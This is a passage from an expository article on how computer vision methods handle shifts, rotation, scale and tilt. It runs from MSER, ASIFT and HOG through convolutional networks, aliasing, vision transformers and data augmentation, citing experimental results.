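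MSER, short for maximally stable extremal regions, starts from brightness instead. *A Comparison of Affine Region Detectors* (Mikolajczyk, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2006) explains that the detector applies every possible threshold to the image and follows the connected regions that appear. It keeps those whose area hardly changes over a range of thresholds. For example, a sign of brightness 200 on a wall of brightness 50 keeps the same outline at every threshold in between. The regions depend only on which pixels are brighter than which others, so any lighting change that preserves this order leaves them unchanged.

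The regions can have any shape. To compare them with those from other detectors, Mikolajczyk and colleagues replaced each region with the ellipse that has the same centre and second-order moments, which they could then map to a circle. Hu had used the same quantities, but computed them for one whole object instead of hundreds of small regions.

### Six detectors and a question about tilt

Mikolajczyk and colleagues compared six affine detectors on eight sets of six photographs. In two sets the viewpoint changed by up to about 60 degrees, and in two the camera rotated and zoomed by up to a factor of about four. Two sets had increasing blur, one had increasing JPEG compression and one had changing light. For viewpoint, zoom and blur, one set in each pair showed a scene with distinct edges, such as graffiti, and the other showed a repetitive texture, such as a brick wall.

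To measure repeatability, they projected each region from one photograph onto the other. Two regions counted as the same if the area they shared was at least 60% of the area they covered together. Large regions pass this test more easily, so they first rescaled each pair by the factor that gave the reference region a standard size.

Changes of viewpoint were the hardest. Repeatability was between 40% and 78% at 20 degrees, depending on the detector and scene, and between 10% and 46% at the steepest angles. MSER did best in both viewpoint sets and under changing light, but it did worse under blur, which softens the boundaries of the regions. The Hessian-affine detector, which detects blobs instead of corners but adapts its ellipses in the same way as Harris-affine, did best under zoom. Mikolajczyk and colleagues concluded that no detector was best for everything and recommended combining several.

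All six detectors adapt to tilt, so this test could not show whether adapting was worthwhile. In a 2004 paper, Mikolajczyk and Schmid compared Harris-affine with Harris-Laplace, a version that keeps its windows round. The round windows were more repeatable under zoom alone and better for weak tilts, but they broke down at a viewpoint change of about 40 degrees, where Harris-affine still found enough points. Adapting the windows into ellipses was also slow. On the same image and computer, Harris-affine took 36 seconds and SIFT's difference of Gaussians took 0.7 seconds.

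Lowe cites an earlier result by Mikolajczyk in which the crossover also came at about 40 degrees. When Lowe compared Harris-affine with his own measurements of SIFT, he found the crossover at about 50 degrees. Beyond that, Harris-affine kept a repeatability of close to 40% out to 70 degrees. This second comparison is rougher because Lowe had stretched his images by computer, while Mikolajczyk had used photographs.

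Geometry helps explain why the crossover comes so late. A 40-degree tilt shrinks a pattern to 77% of its width, and a 50-degree tilt shrinks it to 64%. Up to those angles, a round window still covers mostly the right piece of surface, and SIFT's pooling absorbs much of the remaining shift. Fitting an ellipse instead requires estimating its length, width and direction from the same few pixels, and noise affects all three estimates. At small tilts, these errors can be larger than the distortion the ellipse is meant to correct.

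In *Local Invariant Feature Detectors*, Tuytelaars and Mikolajczyk (2007) make the same distinction in general terms. They recommend modelling large deformations mathematically and removing them, but say that for small ones, making the features less sensitive is often enough. Lowe adds that affine invariance seldom helps with solid objects, because parts of them disappear from view long before the tilt of any one surface becomes a problem.

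### Simulating tilts and pooling over sizes

A program can also avoid estimating the tilt. Lowe describes a method by Pritchard and Heidrich (2003), who made four tilted copies of each stored picture to simulate 60-degree changes of viewpoint, and extracted SIFT features from those too. A new photograph needs no extra processing, but the database becomes about three times as large.

Morel and Yu (2009) turned this into a systematic search in *ASIFT*. Their program simulates tilts by squeezing both photographs by factors of √2, 2, 2√2, 4 and 4√2, each in many directions. It then runs SIFT on every copy and compares the results, so SIFT still handles position, size and rotation. ASIFT processes many transformed copies, as averaging over transformations does, but it keeps their descriptors separate and so loses no detail.

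Processing all these copies takes less computation than it sounds. For a squeeze by a factor t, the directions are 72/t degrees apart, so a half-turn needs about 2.5t copies. Each copy has 1/t of the original area, so every level of tilt adds 2.5 times the original area. Five levels plus the original make 13.5 times the area, and a first pass at low resolution avoids most of the computation.

Morel and Yu report matching views with a relative squeeze as high as 36, compared with about 2 for SIFT, 2.5 for Harris-affine and 10 for MSER. A factor of 36 can arise when two cameras each see a surface squeezed by a factor of 6 in perpendicular directions. Few applications involve such views, but for those that do, the result suggests that the difficulty was estimating the tilt reliably, since they used the ordinary SIFT descriptor.

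The estimate of size can also be wrong, for example when a neighbouring object disturbs the response. *Domain-Size Pooling in Local Descriptors* (Dong and Soatto, 2015) addresses this with DSP-SIFT, which cuts out windows of several sizes around the same keypoint, rescales them to a common grid, and averages their gradient histograms before normalising. This adds pooling over size to SIFT's pooling over small shifts in position, and the descriptor still has 128 numbers.

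The averaging in DSP-SIFT blurs the distinction between a small detail and a slightly larger one. DSP-SIFT still matched photographs better than SIFT and the neural-network descriptors that Dong and Soatto tested, and it needed no training. It combines both basic routes to invariance, using the keypoint to get an approximate standard form and averaging to compensate for the error in it.

### Visual words

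Recognising a kind of object is a different problem from finding the same object again. No transformation of the picture turns one bicycle into another, so two bicycles have no exactly corresponding patches to match. A popular approach in the 2000s was to count features instead, as a program can sort documents by counting their words.

The program collects descriptors from many training images and groups similar ones into clusters. Each cluster is a visual word, and a new patch gets the word of the nearest cluster. The program then represents the image as a list of word frequencies. If a picture contains two "eye" patches, one "mouth" patch and no "wheel" patches, its list is 2/3, 1/3, 0. Moving the mouth above the eyes does not change the list, because the list doesn't record where the patches are.

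The frequencies are therefore invariant to any rearrangement of the patches, including many that no camera could produce. They can still be enough to identify the object, since an eye anywhere in the picture is good evidence of a face. But they mix the object with its background, and Zhang and colleagues found that a classifier trained on pictures with monotonous backgrounds did badly on pictures with more varied backgrounds.

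Zhang and colleagues also tested how much invariance the patches themselves should have. They used the same two detectors, one for corners and one for blobs, at three levels. The first standardised only size, the second also rotated each patch to its main gradient direction, and the third also turned ellipses into circles. They described every patch with SIFT, summarised each image by 40 clusters, and compared images by how much the clusters of one would have to move to become those of the other. A support vector machine, a standard method for learning a boundary between classes, did the rest. The percentages of correct answers with both detectors together were:

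| Images | Size only | Size and rotation | Size, rotation and tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| UIUCTex (textures from many angles) | 92.2 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| KTH-TIPS (textures) | 94.4 | 92.7 | 90.0 |
| Brodatz (textures) | 94.4 | 94.0 | 91.3 |
| Xerox7 (seven kinds of object) | 94.7 | 92.2 | 91.4 |
| Graz (bicycles) | 91.9 | 91.3 | 90.5 |
| PASCAL (cars) | 92.4 | 89.0 | 88.7 |

The least invariant features came first on five of the six sets, though some of the gaps were small. On the Graz images, results varied by nearly three points between random splits of the data, which is more than the difference between the columns.

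Those five sets contain almost no rotation. In Xerox7, for example, no face leans by more than 45 degrees and no car is upside down. Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why the unneeded invariance did harm. Normalising a patch may remove information that helps to tell classes apart, such as whether an edge is horizontal or vertical, and more invariant detectors may be less stable.

Their experiment does not separate the two. But the first two columns use the same patches at the same sizes and differ only in rotation. Part of the loss may come from setting the angle by averaging all the gradient directions in the patch. Using histogram peaks, as Lowe did, would probably have been more reliable.

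### Where strong invariance pays

On UIUCTex, standardising rotation reduced the error rate from 7.8% to 2.0%. The dataset shows materials such as cloth and bark from many angles and distances, and the test used only 20 training pictures per class. Bark has no fixed upright direction in a close-up, so its orientation doesn't help identify the class. Also correcting for tilt made no difference, even though many of the surfaces were tilted.

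The way the program removes rotation also affected accuracy here. With size and rotation standardised, SIFT scored 98.0% on UIUCTex and RIFT 96.0%, and giving RIFT as many numbers as SIFT did not help. So discarding the arrangement of the rings lowered accuracy even where full rotation invariance was needed.

The same reasoning applies to aerial photographs and to cells on a microscope slide, which can lie at any angle. Schmid and Mohr's system recognised the aerial photographs in its database from other viewpoints. It failed only on a piece of harbour that showed nothing but water, where the detector found no reliable corners. For a robot that may see a familiar wall from the side, or a collection of tourist photographs with no common viewpoint, tolerance to tilt is worth some loss on the easy pairs.

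### Putting layout back

For everyday scenes, making features less invariant worked better. *Beyond Bags of Features* (Lazebnik, Schmid and Ponce, 2006) introduced the spatial pyramid, which counts visual words in the whole picture, then in each quarter, and then in each sixteenth. This gives 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 lists of counts, and the finer lists get more weight when two pictures are compared. A picture with sky at the top and sand at the bottom therefore has different counts from one with the two swapped.

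With a vocabulary of 200 words, this raised accuracy from 72.2% to 81.1% on 15 kinds of scene, and from 41.2% to 64.6% on Caltech101, a collection of 101 kinds of object. The Caltech101 gain probably overstates the benefit for ordinary photographs because, as Zhang and colleagues note, its objects tend to sit in the centre of the picture in similar poses. If an object moves from the left half of the picture to the right, the coarsest list stays the same but the finer ones change.

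Dalal and Triggs (2005) kept even more of the layout in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection*. Their descriptor, HOG, covers a window of 64 by 128 pixels, about the shape of a standing person. It divides the window into cells of 8 by 8 pixels and makes a histogram of gradient directions in each, much as SIFT does. It has no keypoints and never rotates the window, so the person's head has to be at the top.

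HOG uses nine gradient directions over a half-turn, so it treats a change from dark to light the same as one from light to dark. This suits detecting people, whose clothes may be lighter or darker than the background. To cope with uneven lighting, HOG normalises the cells in overlapping blocks of four. A window has 7 × 15 = 105 blocks with 36 numbers each, or 3,780 numbers. A linear classifier takes a weighted sum of these to decide whether a person is present.

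The program finds a person's position and size by searching. It slides the window across the picture, shrinks the picture a little, and repeats, so that a person of any size above the minimum fits the window at some step. This avoids errors from estimating size, but the program has to check many windows. A 640 by 480 picture has about 8,000 with steps of 8 pixels and a shrinking factor of 1.2.

Dalal and Triggs first tried HOG on an existing set of pedestrian pictures. It separated people from background almost perfectly, so they collected a harder set. On the new set, HOG found about 89% of the people with one false alarm per 10,000 windows, or nearly one per picture. The best earlier detector they tested, which used differences in brightness between blocks of the image, gave more than ten times as many false alarms.

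Their experiments also measured the effect of adding tolerance in the wrong place. Blurring the picture by 2 pixels before taking gradients made the result less sensitive to small shifts but lowered the share of people found from 89% to 80%. Taking sharp gradients and then pooling them over cells worked better, because blurring first lets neighbouring light and dark edges cancel.

### Learning how much invariance to use

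Until then, researchers had mostly chosen the level of invariance by hand. Varma and Ray (2007) let the training data decide in *Learning the Discriminative Power-Invariance Trade-Off*. They computed several descriptors for every image, some with no invariance and others invariant to rotation, size or tilt. Each descriptor k gives its own measure of how similar two images are, Kₖ, and the classifier uses the weighted sum

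K = d₁K₁ + d₂K₂ + d₃K₃ + …

Training sets the non-negative weights d and the boundary between the classes together. A penalty on the weights pushes those of unhelpful descriptors towards zero. Zhang and colleagues had also combined descriptors, but they added the distances with equal weight.

Varma and Ray use handwritten digits to explain why no single level of invariance is always best. A fully rotation-invariant feature confuses 6 with 9, so it is bad for reading all ten digits. It is useful if the task is only to tell 4 from 9 and the digits may lie at any angle. But 4 and 9 look alike, so with enough training examples at every angle, a less invariant feature that preserves more detail could do better.

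## Convolution and pooling: tolerance to shifts in neural networks

Varma and Ray learned from training data how heavily to weight each descriptor, but people still designed the descriptors. A convolutional neural network also learns its filters, by adjusting their weights to reduce its errors on example images. It applies the same small filters at every position in the image, pools the responses over neighbouring positions, and passes the result to further layers of the same kind. This arrangement, which makes the network tolerate shifts, is still designed by hand and is older than SIFT.

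### From the cat's visual cortex to the neocognitron

About sixty years ago, the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found two types of neuron in the visual cortex of cats, simple cells and complex cells. According to *Artificial Visual System for Orientation Detection Based on Hubel–Wiesel Model*, simple cells responded best to an edge in a particular direction at a fixed place. Complex cells also preferred one direction but responded to the edge anywhere within a larger region. *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* describes how a simple cell's response to a striped pattern depends on the position of the stripes, while a complex cell responds strongly over a wide range of positions. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each complex cell collects signals from several simple cells that prefer the same direction at neighbouring places.

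Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron (1980), a neural network for recognising characters, alternated layers of simulated simple and complex cells. Each pair of layers detected larger parts of a character and tolerated larger shifts than the pair before. Fukushima wrote that shifting a pattern did not affect the final layer's response "at all", as Azulay and Weiss (2018) recount in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* In Fukushima's experiments, the output also stayed the same when characters changed slightly in size or shape, even if they had not been in the training set.

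From the late 1980s, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained networks with this structure to read handwritten digits. They used backpropagation, which calculates how the network's error depends on each weight, so training can adjust all the layers together. Their early networks pooled by averaging. In 1999, Riesenhuber and Poggio proposed HMAX, a model of the visual cortex in which a complex cell passes on its strongest input rather than the average of its inputs. This operation, called max pooling, keeps weak responses from diluting a strong one near them. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, notes that max pooling gave better results in practice and became the usual choice.

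### How much shift pooling tolerates

A convolution is equivariant to shifts, so when the image moves, the filter's responses move with it. Suppose a filter gives the responses 0 0 5 0 0 0 0 0 along a row, and max pooling keeps the largest value in each block of four, giving 5 0. If the image moves one cell to the right, the 5 is still in the first block and the result stays the same. If it moves another cell, the 5 enters the second block and the result becomes 0 5. If the 5 is equally likely to start anywhere in a block, a one-cell shift changes the result a quarter of the time.

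Stacking layers increases the tolerance. If each pooling layer halves the number of rows and columns, five of them reduce a 224-by-224 image to a 7-by-7 grid, whose neighbouring values are 32 pixels apart in the original image. Many networks then use fully connected layers, which have separate weights for each position in the grid, so they can treat the same feature differently depending on where it appears.

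Others use global average pooling, which averages each filter's responses over the entire grid. Azulay and Weiss point out that this average is exactly invariant to shifts if no layer has skipped any positions. It is the group average that Pitts and McCulloch described, with a filter's response at one place as the measurement. As on the ring of four cells, it can distinguish patterns only if a nonlinear step comes before the averaging. The average also discards the relative positions of parts, except for those the filters had already combined.

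### SIFT as a one-layer network

SIFT's descriptor is close to a small network with fixed weights:

1. Convolve the patch with difference kernels in eight directions, 45 degrees apart.
2. Replace negative responses with zero (rectification), so that opposite edges go to different channels instead of cancelling.
3. Add up the responses in each of 16 cells, which gives 128 numbers.
4. Normalise them, clip the large ones, and normalise again.

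The match is approximate. SIFT splits a gradient at 30 degrees between the 0-degree and 45-degree directions only. For a gradient of length 1, the rectified filters give 0.87 at 0 degrees and 0.97 at 45, but also 0.50 at 90 and 0.26 at −45. Reproducing SIFT's narrower response requires a different nonlinear step. SIFT also first puts the patch in a standard position, size and orientation, whereas a convolutional network filters the whole picture as it is and so relies on averaging alone for its built-in invariance.

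The resemblance does not show that one method came from the other. LeCun's networks preceded SIFT by about ten years, and Lowe credits the idea of tolerating small shifts to the simulated complex cells of Edelman and colleagues. Both methods trace back to Hubel and Wiesel's work, but through different researchers.

LeCun drew the parallel himself. In slides from about 2008, LeCun, in *Panel on Shape Representation*, described the vision systems of the time as a single stage of local feature detectors, pooling and a classifier, and predicted that the field would move to several stages. He thought that people could design the first layer, "but not the next layers". The slides also give recognition rates on Caltech101 for systems with one stage of filters followed by pooling and a linear classifier:

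| Filters and the steps around them | Correct |
|---|---|
| Learned filters, then a sigmoid (a smooth step function) | 16% |
| Learned filters, then absolute values | 51% |
| The same, with normalisation before and after | 58% |
| Designed Gabor filters at several sizes, with rectification and normalisation | 59% |

Gabor filters are short wave patterns with chosen angles and widths. The designed filters did about as well as the learned ones, but changing the nonlinear step raised the score by 35 points, probably because positive and negative responses cancel during pooling unless their signs are removed first.

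A two-stage convolutional network trained on the labels alone scored only 20% on Caltech101, which has few pictures per category. LeCun attributed the success of such networks elsewhere to large amounts of data. In 2008, then, the evidence still favoured designed features for object recognition.

### The 2012 ImageNet competition

ImageNet is a collection of millions of labelled photographs from the web. Its 2012 competition provided about 1.2 million of them for training, in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per test picture, and the picture counted as an error if all five were wrong.

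A convolutional network called SuperVision came first in ImageNet's results, with an error of 15.3%. ISI, a team from the University of Tokyo, came second with 26.2%. ISI combined SIFT with three other hand-crafted descriptors and summarised them with Fisher vectors. These extend visual words by also recording how the descriptors assigned to a word differ from its typical member. The next two teams also used SIFT and Fisher vectors, and their errors were within one percentage point of ISI's.

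SuperVision's best entry used extra training pictures, so the fairer comparison is the team's 16.4% error with only the supplied pictures. Both entries averaged several networks. A single network had an error of 18.2%, according to Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of their 2012 paper with added commentary. That is still eight percentage points lower than ISI's error. In ImageNet's later analysis, SuperVision also did better on nearly all the categories.

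The network had five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. Its first stage contains the same kinds of operation as SIFT:

| Operation | SIFT | First stage of SuperVision |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | 8 fixed directions | 96 learned kernels, 11 by 11 pixels in three colours |
| Nonlinear step | Sorts gradients by direction | Sets negative values to zero |
| Normalisation | Over the whole descriptor, after pooling | Among neighbouring filters at each place, before pooling |
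| Pooling | Weighted sum over a cell | Largest value in a 3 by 3 block, in steps of 2 |

SuperVision dropped the designed filters and the fixed procedure for combining descriptors into one summary of the image. Several of the hand-crafted entries had already dropped keypoints and computed SIFT on a dense grid instead. In training, SuperVision's first layer learned kernels that responded to stripes of particular directions and widths, similar to the edge filters people had designed, and others that responded to coloured blobs.

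AlexNet kept local filters, pooling and weight sharing from earlier convolutional networks. Weight sharing applies the same kernel at every position. The first layer has 96 × 363 = 34,848 kernel weights and 290,400 outputs. If every output had its own 363 weights, this layer alone would need about 105 million, more than the 60 million parameters in the whole network. Besides providing equivariance to shifts, weight sharing therefore makes the network small enough to train.

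Depth also mattered, since removing any of the middle layers raised the error on the first guess by about two percentage points. The competition does not show how much of SuperVision's advantage came from learning the filters and how much from having more layers. The network's large training set was also essential, and Krizhevsky and colleagues call ImageNet's data the missing ingredient. Training on shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures kept the network from overfitting.

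### The argument about hand design

Many vision researchers had believed that a recognition system had to be carefully designed by hand. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that a leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. They argue that hand-engineered methods do not scale as well as a general learning procedure with enough data and computation. Most of the field switched to deep networks within a year or two of the competition. Lowe had taken an interest in this kind of architecture earlier, and LeCun's slides list a 2006 version of HMAX by Mutch and Lowe.

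In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton extended the argument to all of artificial intelligence and included SIFT among the ideas that vision researchers had discarded. In the lecture *Computer vision*, Lazebnik summarises the lesson as data and computation winning over cleverness in the long run. Lazebnik lists geometric invariants among the dead ends of the 1980s and says that researchers distracted themselves with "fancy math" when nothing worked. But Lazebnik also ranks Lowe's 2004 paper among the ten best of classical vision and mentions SIFT as a method that the field at first wrongly ignored.

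In *A Better Lesson* (2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton that people had designed convolutional networks to handle objects anywhere in the frame, and that learning this from data too would require far more computation. Sutton had acknowledged in his essay that modern networks keep convolution and certain kinds of invariance. Krizhevsky and colleagues similarly say in their paper that a network needs prior knowledge to compensate for the data it lacks, and that convolution supplies "mostly correct" assumptions about images.

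Vision transformers, a newer type of network, have since given Sutton's side more support. They have much less knowledge about position built in than convolutional networks do, yet they now dominate many vision tasks. But Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, note that transformers typically need massive datasets to do so. The advantage of building in knowledge about shifts therefore seems to depend on how much data is available. Even transformers share weights, applying the same ones to every part of the picture.

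### Why one pixel can change the answer

The invariance built into convolutional networks is also weaker than Fukushima's description suggests. Max pooling over non-overlapping pairs turns the signal 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 into 0 1 0 1. If the signal shifts one cell to the left and wraps round, it becomes 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0, and pooling gives 1 1 1 1. Global averaging afterwards does not remove the difference, since the averages are 1/2 and 1.

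Zhang, who gives this example, separates max pooling into two operations. The first is equivariant. It takes the larger of a cell and its right-hand neighbour at every position, which gives 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1. The second operation keeps every other value, so its result depends on whether it starts with the first value or the second.

In signal processing, this is called aliasing. According to the sampling theorem, samples taken every s pixels can represent a pattern correctly only if it contains no waves shorter than 2s pixels. Finer detail shows up as a false coarser pattern, which changes with the position of the sampling grid. InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks Azulay and Weiss tested, keeps one position in 60 in each direction by its last layers. Exact invariance is therefore guaranteed for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

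Azulay and Weiss tested three common networks by moving 1,000 test images by one pixel. When they cropped a photograph and then moved the crop, the networks changed their answer for 6 to 7% of the images. When they shrank the photograph and moved it on a black background, the figure was 18 to 20%. For other trained versions of two of these networks, it was 11% and 29%. They applied the same small shift to every image rather than searching for one that would fool the network. The networks were most stable on pictures that resembled their training examples.

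They also trained classifiers on the outputs of intermediate layers. A one-pixel shift changed the classifier's answer less than 5% of the time for early layers, but more often for deeper layers, where the network had skipped more positions.

### Blurring before skipping

Zhang blurs the values after taking the maximum and before subsampling. A kernel with weights 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 turns 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 into 0.5 0.75 1 0.75 0.5 0.75 1 0.75. Keeping every second value then gives 0.5 1 0.5 1 when starting from the first value, or 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75 when starting from the second. These two outputs are closer to each other than they would be without the blur, and both average 0.75, so global average pooling gives the same result for both.

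SIFT already pooled this way. It divides each gradient between neighbouring cells, a step that standard max pooling left out. SIFT's weights have the same triangular shape as Zhang's kernel but are spread wider, because its cells are four samples apart instead of two.

In ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, the blur raised the share of images that received the same label under two different shifts by up to 2.1 percentage points. It also raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, although one might expect blurring to remove useful detail.

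Azulay and Weiss found that the blur only partly solved the problem. In their test with shrunken photographs, the answer still changed about 15% of the time in networks with the blur. They use a single dot to illustrate how nonlinear steps can create new fine detail after the blur has removed the original detail. Blurring the dot and keeping every second value gives 0 4 4 0 for one position of the dot and 1 6 1 0 for the next, and both add up to 8. If the next layer sets every value below 5 to zero, the sums become 0 and 6.

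Azulay and Weiss trained a network that kept every position instead of skipping some, and found it perfectly invariant to shifts, with about the same accuracy as an ordinary network. But they used images of only 32 by 32 pixels, and keeping every position in larger images takes a great deal of computation.

Adaptive polyphase sampling chooses the sampling grid from the data. In Zhang's example, the two grids contain 0 1 0 1 and 1 1 1 1. A rule that keeps the grid with the larger total selects 1 1 1 1 for both signals. This reduces the signal to a standard form instead of averaging it. It works exactly for whole-pixel shifts with wrap-around, but a half-pixel shift changes the values on both grids.

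### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers. It usually adds a code for the patch's position, and attention layers then combine information from different patches. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) point out in *Alias-Free ViT* that this cutting is equivalent to a convolution that moves in steps of a whole patch. A one-pixel shift therefore changes the contents of every patch. The position codes also make the output depend on location, even when the picture shifts by whole patches.

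They modified a transformer called XCiT to remove these problems. The new version has no position codes, reduces the resolution in several small steps with a filter before each, and filters around its nonlinear steps. Its attention layers, like XCiT's, multiply pairs of features at each position and add up the products over all positions. These sums stay the same when the image shifts, for the same reason that the averages on the ring do. The sums determine how the layer mixes the features at each position, so its output shifts with the image.

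| Version of XCiT-Small | Accuracy | Same label after a whole-pixel shift | Same label after a half-pixel shift | Accuracy at the worst whole-pixel shift | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 70.9% | 69 hours |
| Adaptive grid | 81.3% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 81.3% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.3% | 487 hours |

For the fifth column, Michaeli and Soudry tried every shift of up to six pixels in each direction and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly every time. Accuracy fell by 11 points for the ordinary version and by half a point for the alias-free one. But the alias-free version took seven times as long to train, mostly because of the filtering, and the longer training may explain why such designs remain uncommon.

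### Shifts that bring new pixels into view

In these tests, pixels shifted off one side of the image reappeared on the other. When a real camera turns slightly, one strip of the scene leaves the view and a new strip enters. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitated this by moving a 224-pixel crop within a 256-pixel image. They tested ResNet50, the more recent convolutional network ConvNeXt, and two large models that people use as a basis for many tasks, Open-CLIP and DINOv2. Open-CLIP learned from captioned images and DINOv2 from unlabeled ones.

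They checked whether the label changed, and also whether the network's internal description of the image changed enough to matter. For the second test, they used the description to find the most similar of 1,300 other pictures in the same category, and checked whether a shift led to a different picture. The results for one-pixel shifts were:

| Model | Same label after a random shift | Same label after the worst shift | Same nearest picture after the worst shift |
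|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 94.5% | 86.5% | 46.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 97.9% | 94.4% | 65.6% |
| Open-CLIP | 94.4% | 85.4% | 57.0% |
| DINOv2 | 97.6% | 93.5% | 62.4% |
| Alias-free convolutional network | 99.1% | 97.3% | 89.8% |
| DINOv2 with a selected crop | 99.5% | 98.8% | 95.1% |

DINOv2's labels were fairly stable, but for nearly 40% of the images, some one-pixel shift changed which picture was nearest. This is a strict test, because two of the 1,300 pictures may be so close in similarity that a tiny change reverses their order. But it matters for image search, where a user would see a different result. Even the alias-free network, whose output does not change under wrap-around shifts, was not fully stable when shifts brought new pixels into the image.

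The last row of the table shows Shifman and Weiss's own remedy, which needs no retraining. Their program scores every smaller crop of the picture using only the pixels inside it, and passes the highest-scoring crop to the network. After a small shift, the same crop usually still has the highest score, so the network receives exactly the same input. The choice can change only if that crop leaves the frame, a higher-scoring one enters, or the crop's score is no longer a peak among its neighbours. Accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%, at least partly because the crop leaves out some of the picture.

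The scoring filter has a centre and a surrounding ring of opposite sign, similar to the filters that Lindeberg and Lowe used to find blobs. A hand-crafted detector therefore puts the picture in a standard position for a modern network. Scoring with a fixed random filter worked almost as well, with 98.7% of labels unchanged after the worst shift. The crop does not have to be centred on the object, as long as the program chooses the same part of the picture each time.

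### Position effects in 2026

Alabau-Bosque and colleagues modified VGG-16, an older convolutional network still common in measures of image quality. They replaced its fully connected layers with global average pooling and a single small layer, then tested it on 160 ImageNet categories with shifts of up to 50 pixels. Shifting the images lowered accuracy by an average of 6 percentage points, compared with 9 for the original network, and overall accuracy rose from 64% to 66%. A version that also pooled globally after earlier layers lost 5 points. The fully connected layers therefore accounted for only part of the sensitivity to shifts.

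The remaining loss is partly due to aliasing. In a simpler network for handwritten digits, accuracy peaked each time the digit had moved by a multiple of the pooling step, whether the step was two, three or four pixels. Accuracy on the photographs may also have fallen for another reason. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues filled the space left empty by a shift by surrounding each photograph with copies of itself, so a large shift can cut an object in two and place its halves at opposite edges.

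Large transformers also have errors tied to particular positions. *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (2026) describes training a network to reproduce the features of several existing models. These features contain fixed noise patterns that depend on position in the frame rather than on the picture's content, such as "holes" along the border in one model. A network that copies the features would learn the noise too. The training therefore shifts the pictures so that the new network has no information about exactly which position it must match and cannot predict the position-dependent noise.

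Such errors do not always affect the final task. *What DINO saw* (2026) used a simple classifier on DINOv2's features to label each part of a picture with the kind of object there. The test transformed the picture, computed its features, and reversed the transformation on the features before classifying them. The overlap between predicted and true regions scored 0.762 for unchanged pictures and 0.760 after a shift with wrap-around. A shift by whole patches would leave the contents of each patch intact, so this does not contradict the one-pixel results. Flipping the picture vertically lowered the score to 0.476, and a quarter turn lowered it to 0.456.

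## Learning invariance from transformed examples

Sharing weights across positions helps a network with shifts but does little for rotation or changes of size. Networks can learn to tolerate these from examples. The designer chooses the transformations that should leave the answer unchanged, and training finds the features. This replaces working out an invariant formula, as Hu did, or a series of steps that standardises each patch, as Lowe did.

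### Tangent propagation

An early method works with derivatives. Let T shift an image x by α pixels, and let f be the network's output. If position should not matter, f(Tx) should stay level as α moves away from zero. Simard, Victorri and colleagues (1991), in *Tangent Prop*, therefore trained networks on the slope of this curve as well as on the correct answers. For an invariant output the slope should be zero, so the training error becomes

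E = Σ (f(x) − y)² + μ Σ (df(Tx)/dα at α = 0)²

Both sums run over the training images, y is the correct output, and μ sets the weight given to the slope. Invariance to rotation or to a change of size requires another term of the same kind.

The slope depends on how fast each pixel changes as the image starts to move. Suppose the row 0 1 2 1 0, with black on either side, moves to the right. Half the difference between each pixel's left and right neighbours gives the approximate rates −0.5, −1, 0, 1 and 0.5. These rates form the tangent vector. An output that adds up all five pixels has a slope of zero and no penalty, while one that copies the fourth pixel has a slope of 1 and a penalty of μ.

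A constant output also has zero slope, but the first sum penalizes it because it gives the wrong answer for most images. A more serious limitation is that a slope describes only very small changes. An output can have zero slope at the original image and still be quite different after the image is rotated 20 degrees.

### Training on transformed copies

Augmentation, which SuperVision used in the 2012 ImageNet competition, transforms the training images and keeps their labels. It is simpler than methods that use derivatives, and it works for large transformations. The transformations don't have to form a group, so they can include cropping, which can't be undone.

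Leen showed in 1994 that, for small transformations, training on transformed copies has nearly the same effect as tangent propagation. For example, if an output is 0.2 too high and has a slope of 1 per pixel, shifting the image by 0.1 pixels in either direction changes the error to 0.3 or 0.1. The average squared error over the two copies is (0.09 + 0.01)/2 = 0.05, compared with 0.04 for the original image. The extra 0.01 is the variance of the shifts times the squared slope, so training on these copies has the same effect as tangent propagation with a penalty weight μ of 0.01.

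Augmentation averages the error over transformations during training, instead of averaging the features afterwards. The trained network therefore needs to process only one copy of each new image but, unlike a network with the symmetry built in, it is not guaranteed to be invariant.

### How strong the transformations should be

Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, derived a limit on how much worse a network does on new, untransformed images than on its augmented training set. With m training images and n transformed copies of each, the average gap is at most

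R · (√(2D) + √(2I₁/m) + √(2I₂/n))

- D measures how far the distribution of the original images differs from that of the augmented ones.
- I₁ is the mutual information between the training images and the trained weights, or roughly how much the network memorises.
- I₂ is the mutual information between the weights and the particular transformations that the program happened to draw. The last term is an average over the training images.
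- R describes how widely the error varies.

Random rotation leaves D at zero for cells on a microscope slide, which already lie at every angle, but makes it large for handwritten digits, which are normally upright. Stronger transformations should reduce memorisation but increase D, which suggests that moderate ones are best.

The proof assumes that very large errors are rare ("sub-Gaussian"), which is true of any error measure with a maximum value. It also assumes that the original images are drawn independently from the distribution on which the network will be tested. The limit it proves can be very loose. With four possible rotations and ten copies per image, the third term alone can be as large as 26 percentage points of error rate.

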